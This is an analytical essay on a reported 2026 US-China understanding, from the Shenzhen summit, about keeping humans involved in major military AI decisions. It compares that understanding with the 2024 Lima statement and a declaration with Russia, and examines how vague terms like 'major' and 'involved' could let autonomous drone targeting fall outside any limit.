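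Bessent's account could still be true. China has said since 2021 that relevant weapons must be under human control, so its leaders would have had little reason to object to what he described. Something like this probably came up, and Xi probably did not disagree. It is much less certain that Xi thought he was making a commitment. If he was only restating Chinese policy, an American official might have mistaken that for agreement to a bargain.

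Bessent's remarks about competition matter even if his account of Xi is too generous. He told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said American AI laboratories must keep their lead over China. A senior member of the administration was therefore willing to say publicly that the United States could race China in AI and still accept a human-control limit. That contradicts the strong version of the race argument, but it does not bind Hegseth, whose department would have to apply any such limit.

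### Rejecting regulation in the same week

In Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, Trump argued against strong AI regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described a warm meeting that left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

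Trump's position may be consistent, since a government can refuse to regulate what companies build and still restrict how its own armed forces use it. The United States and China also agreed on the 2024 statement in the same meeting where they argued over export controls.

But the US position does narrow what the two governments are likely to agree on in Shenzhen. Verifying a limit on autonomous weapons might require common technical standards, records of who approved each attack, or a body to examine complaints. An administration hostile to strong rules will find it easier to affirm a principle than to set up any of these. Minimum guardrails, if Trump meant the phrase literally, would fit that preference.

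### The declaration with Russia

Trump and Xi had a second opportunity to put human control in writing the same day, when they met Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders issued a short joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its fourth and last paragraph reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI or specify who should decide on nuclear use.

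The first part of that paragraph restates a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985 and the five nuclear powers repeated in January 2022, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The dialogue is new, but the leaders set out no steps for managing nuclear risks or limiting arsenals.

They may have left out the Lima principle, which two of the three had already accepted, because of Russia. Sullivan says it had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and Putin would have had to approve every word. The declaration is also brief and covers the United Nations, petroleum and the International Criminal Court, so perhaps nobody proposed adding AI. Either way, the omission suggests that human control had not become a standard phrase for leaders to include whenever they discussed nuclear risk, but it is weak evidence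 about what China would accept from the United States alone.

The dialogue may matter more than the declaration, because the US–China consultations were still suspended and Washington had broken off stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. Arms Control Today noted that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it will join arms control. This single omission may not signal a change in position. Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, China asks whether he will give up 2,000 of his.

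If the United States, China and Russia start talking about nuclear risk, AI in warning and command systems would be an obvious subject. Russian participation would make any agreement more valuable, since a US–China promise doesn't cover Russian systems, but it would also give Russia a chance to block an agreement.

### What "major" could leave out

Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, the effect on weapons would depend on what "major" means, which neither government has defined. A limit could define a major action by its size, its likely harm or whether it starts a war, and each definition would exempt different weapons.

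One version of the rule would require a person to be involved before a major operation is "launched". If a president ordered an attack on an enemy fleet and 5,000 drones then chose their own targets, the two governments could say they had kept this rule because a human launched the operation, even though software made all 5,000 decisions about what to hit. The rule would therefore hardly constrain either military. If it applied to each attack instead, people would have to make those 5,000 decisions themselves, which would rule out much of what the militaries want autonomy for.

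A threshold based on harm has a different weakness. If an action counted as major only when planners expected it to kill more than 50 people, a thousand drones each expected to kill two would all fall below the threshold, even though together they might kill 2,000. Negotiators could close this gap by counting a swarm as one action, but they would then have to decide how close together in time and place the attacks must be. CSIS's proposal to treat the software that directs many drones as part of the weapon raises the same question.

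The size of an operation is also a poor guide to its danger. A rule for major operations would probably not cover a single drone's attack on a nuclear warning radar. It would probably also not cover peacetime incidents such as a shot fired during a routine encounter between two ships, which Kahl's proposal is meant to prevent.

The two militaries already have a forum where they could discuss AI and uncrewed craft. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit, and reviewed how well both sides were following a code of conduct for encounters at sea and in the air. They also agreed on topics for 2027, according to China's Ministry of National Defence. The ministry's brief account does not mention AI or uncrewed craft. Adding them to the agenda would be a modest step that would not require the presidents to agree on what "major" means.

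The word "involved" is as vague as "major". An officer who approves 400 targets with one click is involved in the decision, even if the officer had no time to judge any of them. A military could therefore satisfy Bessent's wording without meeting the standard in Xi's. The phrase about decisions "that SI makes" can also be read as allowing the machine to decide while a person takes some part.

The loosest reading would require little change from either side. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor China's narrow proposed ban rules out drones that find their own targets. Few leaders would let software start a war on its own, and neither side needs to trust the other to accept a rule it would follow anyway. On that reading, Shenzhen resembles Lima in what it affirms and in how little it requires, and it does not refute the weak version of the race argument.

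A stricter reading would require a concession from both militaries. Keeping a person in charge of target selection throughout a large attack would mean giving up speed, and some ability to fight through jamming, in the war they are most likely to fight against each other. No published account shows that Trump and Xi discussed such a requirement.

### Did Shenzhen grow out of Lima?

Bessent's account of Shenzhen extends the subject of the Lima statement from nuclear use to military action in general. But the closest precedent for Shenzhen may be the vaguer 2024 sentence on prudence in military AI, with human involvement replacing prudence.

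There is little evidence that the 2024 statement led to the later agreement. If officials had built on the statement, they would probably have repeated its wording, cited it as a precedent or continued the work through the same negotiating channel. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor China's readout mentions the 2024 statement. The Biden administration's talks with Beijing had lapsed, and Bessent, a Treasury Secretary handling trade, discussed AI with Chinese officials through a different channel.

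The American silence is easy to explain. Trump had called Biden's AI memorandum outdated and replaced it, so he had little reason to credit Biden with the idea. Beijing had less reason to avoid the subject, but it had already left the Lima statement out of its 2025 white paper. Private briefing papers might cite the statement often, but outsiders cannot see them. So far, the public evidence for a link is mostly the order of events.

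Other causes explain the 2026 steps at least as well as the 2024 statement does. China was already using the phrase "human control" for weapons three years before Lima. By September 2026 the heads of American AI companies were warning of catastrophe, which gave Trump and Xi a stronger reason to discuss safety than Biden and Xi had felt. Trump also wanted agreements to announce at a series of summits, and a principle about AI was easier to agree on than a settlement on chips or Taiwan. These causes might have led to the same words in Shenzhen even if Biden and Xi had never met in Lima.

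The Lima statement may still have helped in a less visible way. Chinese officials who had already cleared one sentence on human control with the Americans would find the next one easier to clear, and Xi could endorse the idea in 2026 without taking a new position. That is plausible, but it would make the statement only one of several things that helped, which is less than Sullivan's hope of building from basic principles.

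### The meeting planned for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda is mostly economic. Lawder and Chiacu expect decisions on tariff cuts covering some $30 billion of imports on each side and on the future of the tariff truce. China has not said whether it would join a second three-power meeting in Miami. When a reporter asked about one on 20 November, spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred the reporter to the readout of the first meeting (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2026*, 2026).

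The next meeting of the new AI dialogue was promised for November, but China did not say in its Shenzhen readout whether it took place. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could include military AI if they chose.

The December meeting in Miami could test Bessent's account. A matching sentence on military action in both governments' readouts would settle the matter, and the Shenzhen meeting would then have the kind of record that the Lima meeting had from the first day. If China is silent again, the question would remain open, because China took four months to put the understanding on Iran into a text of its own.
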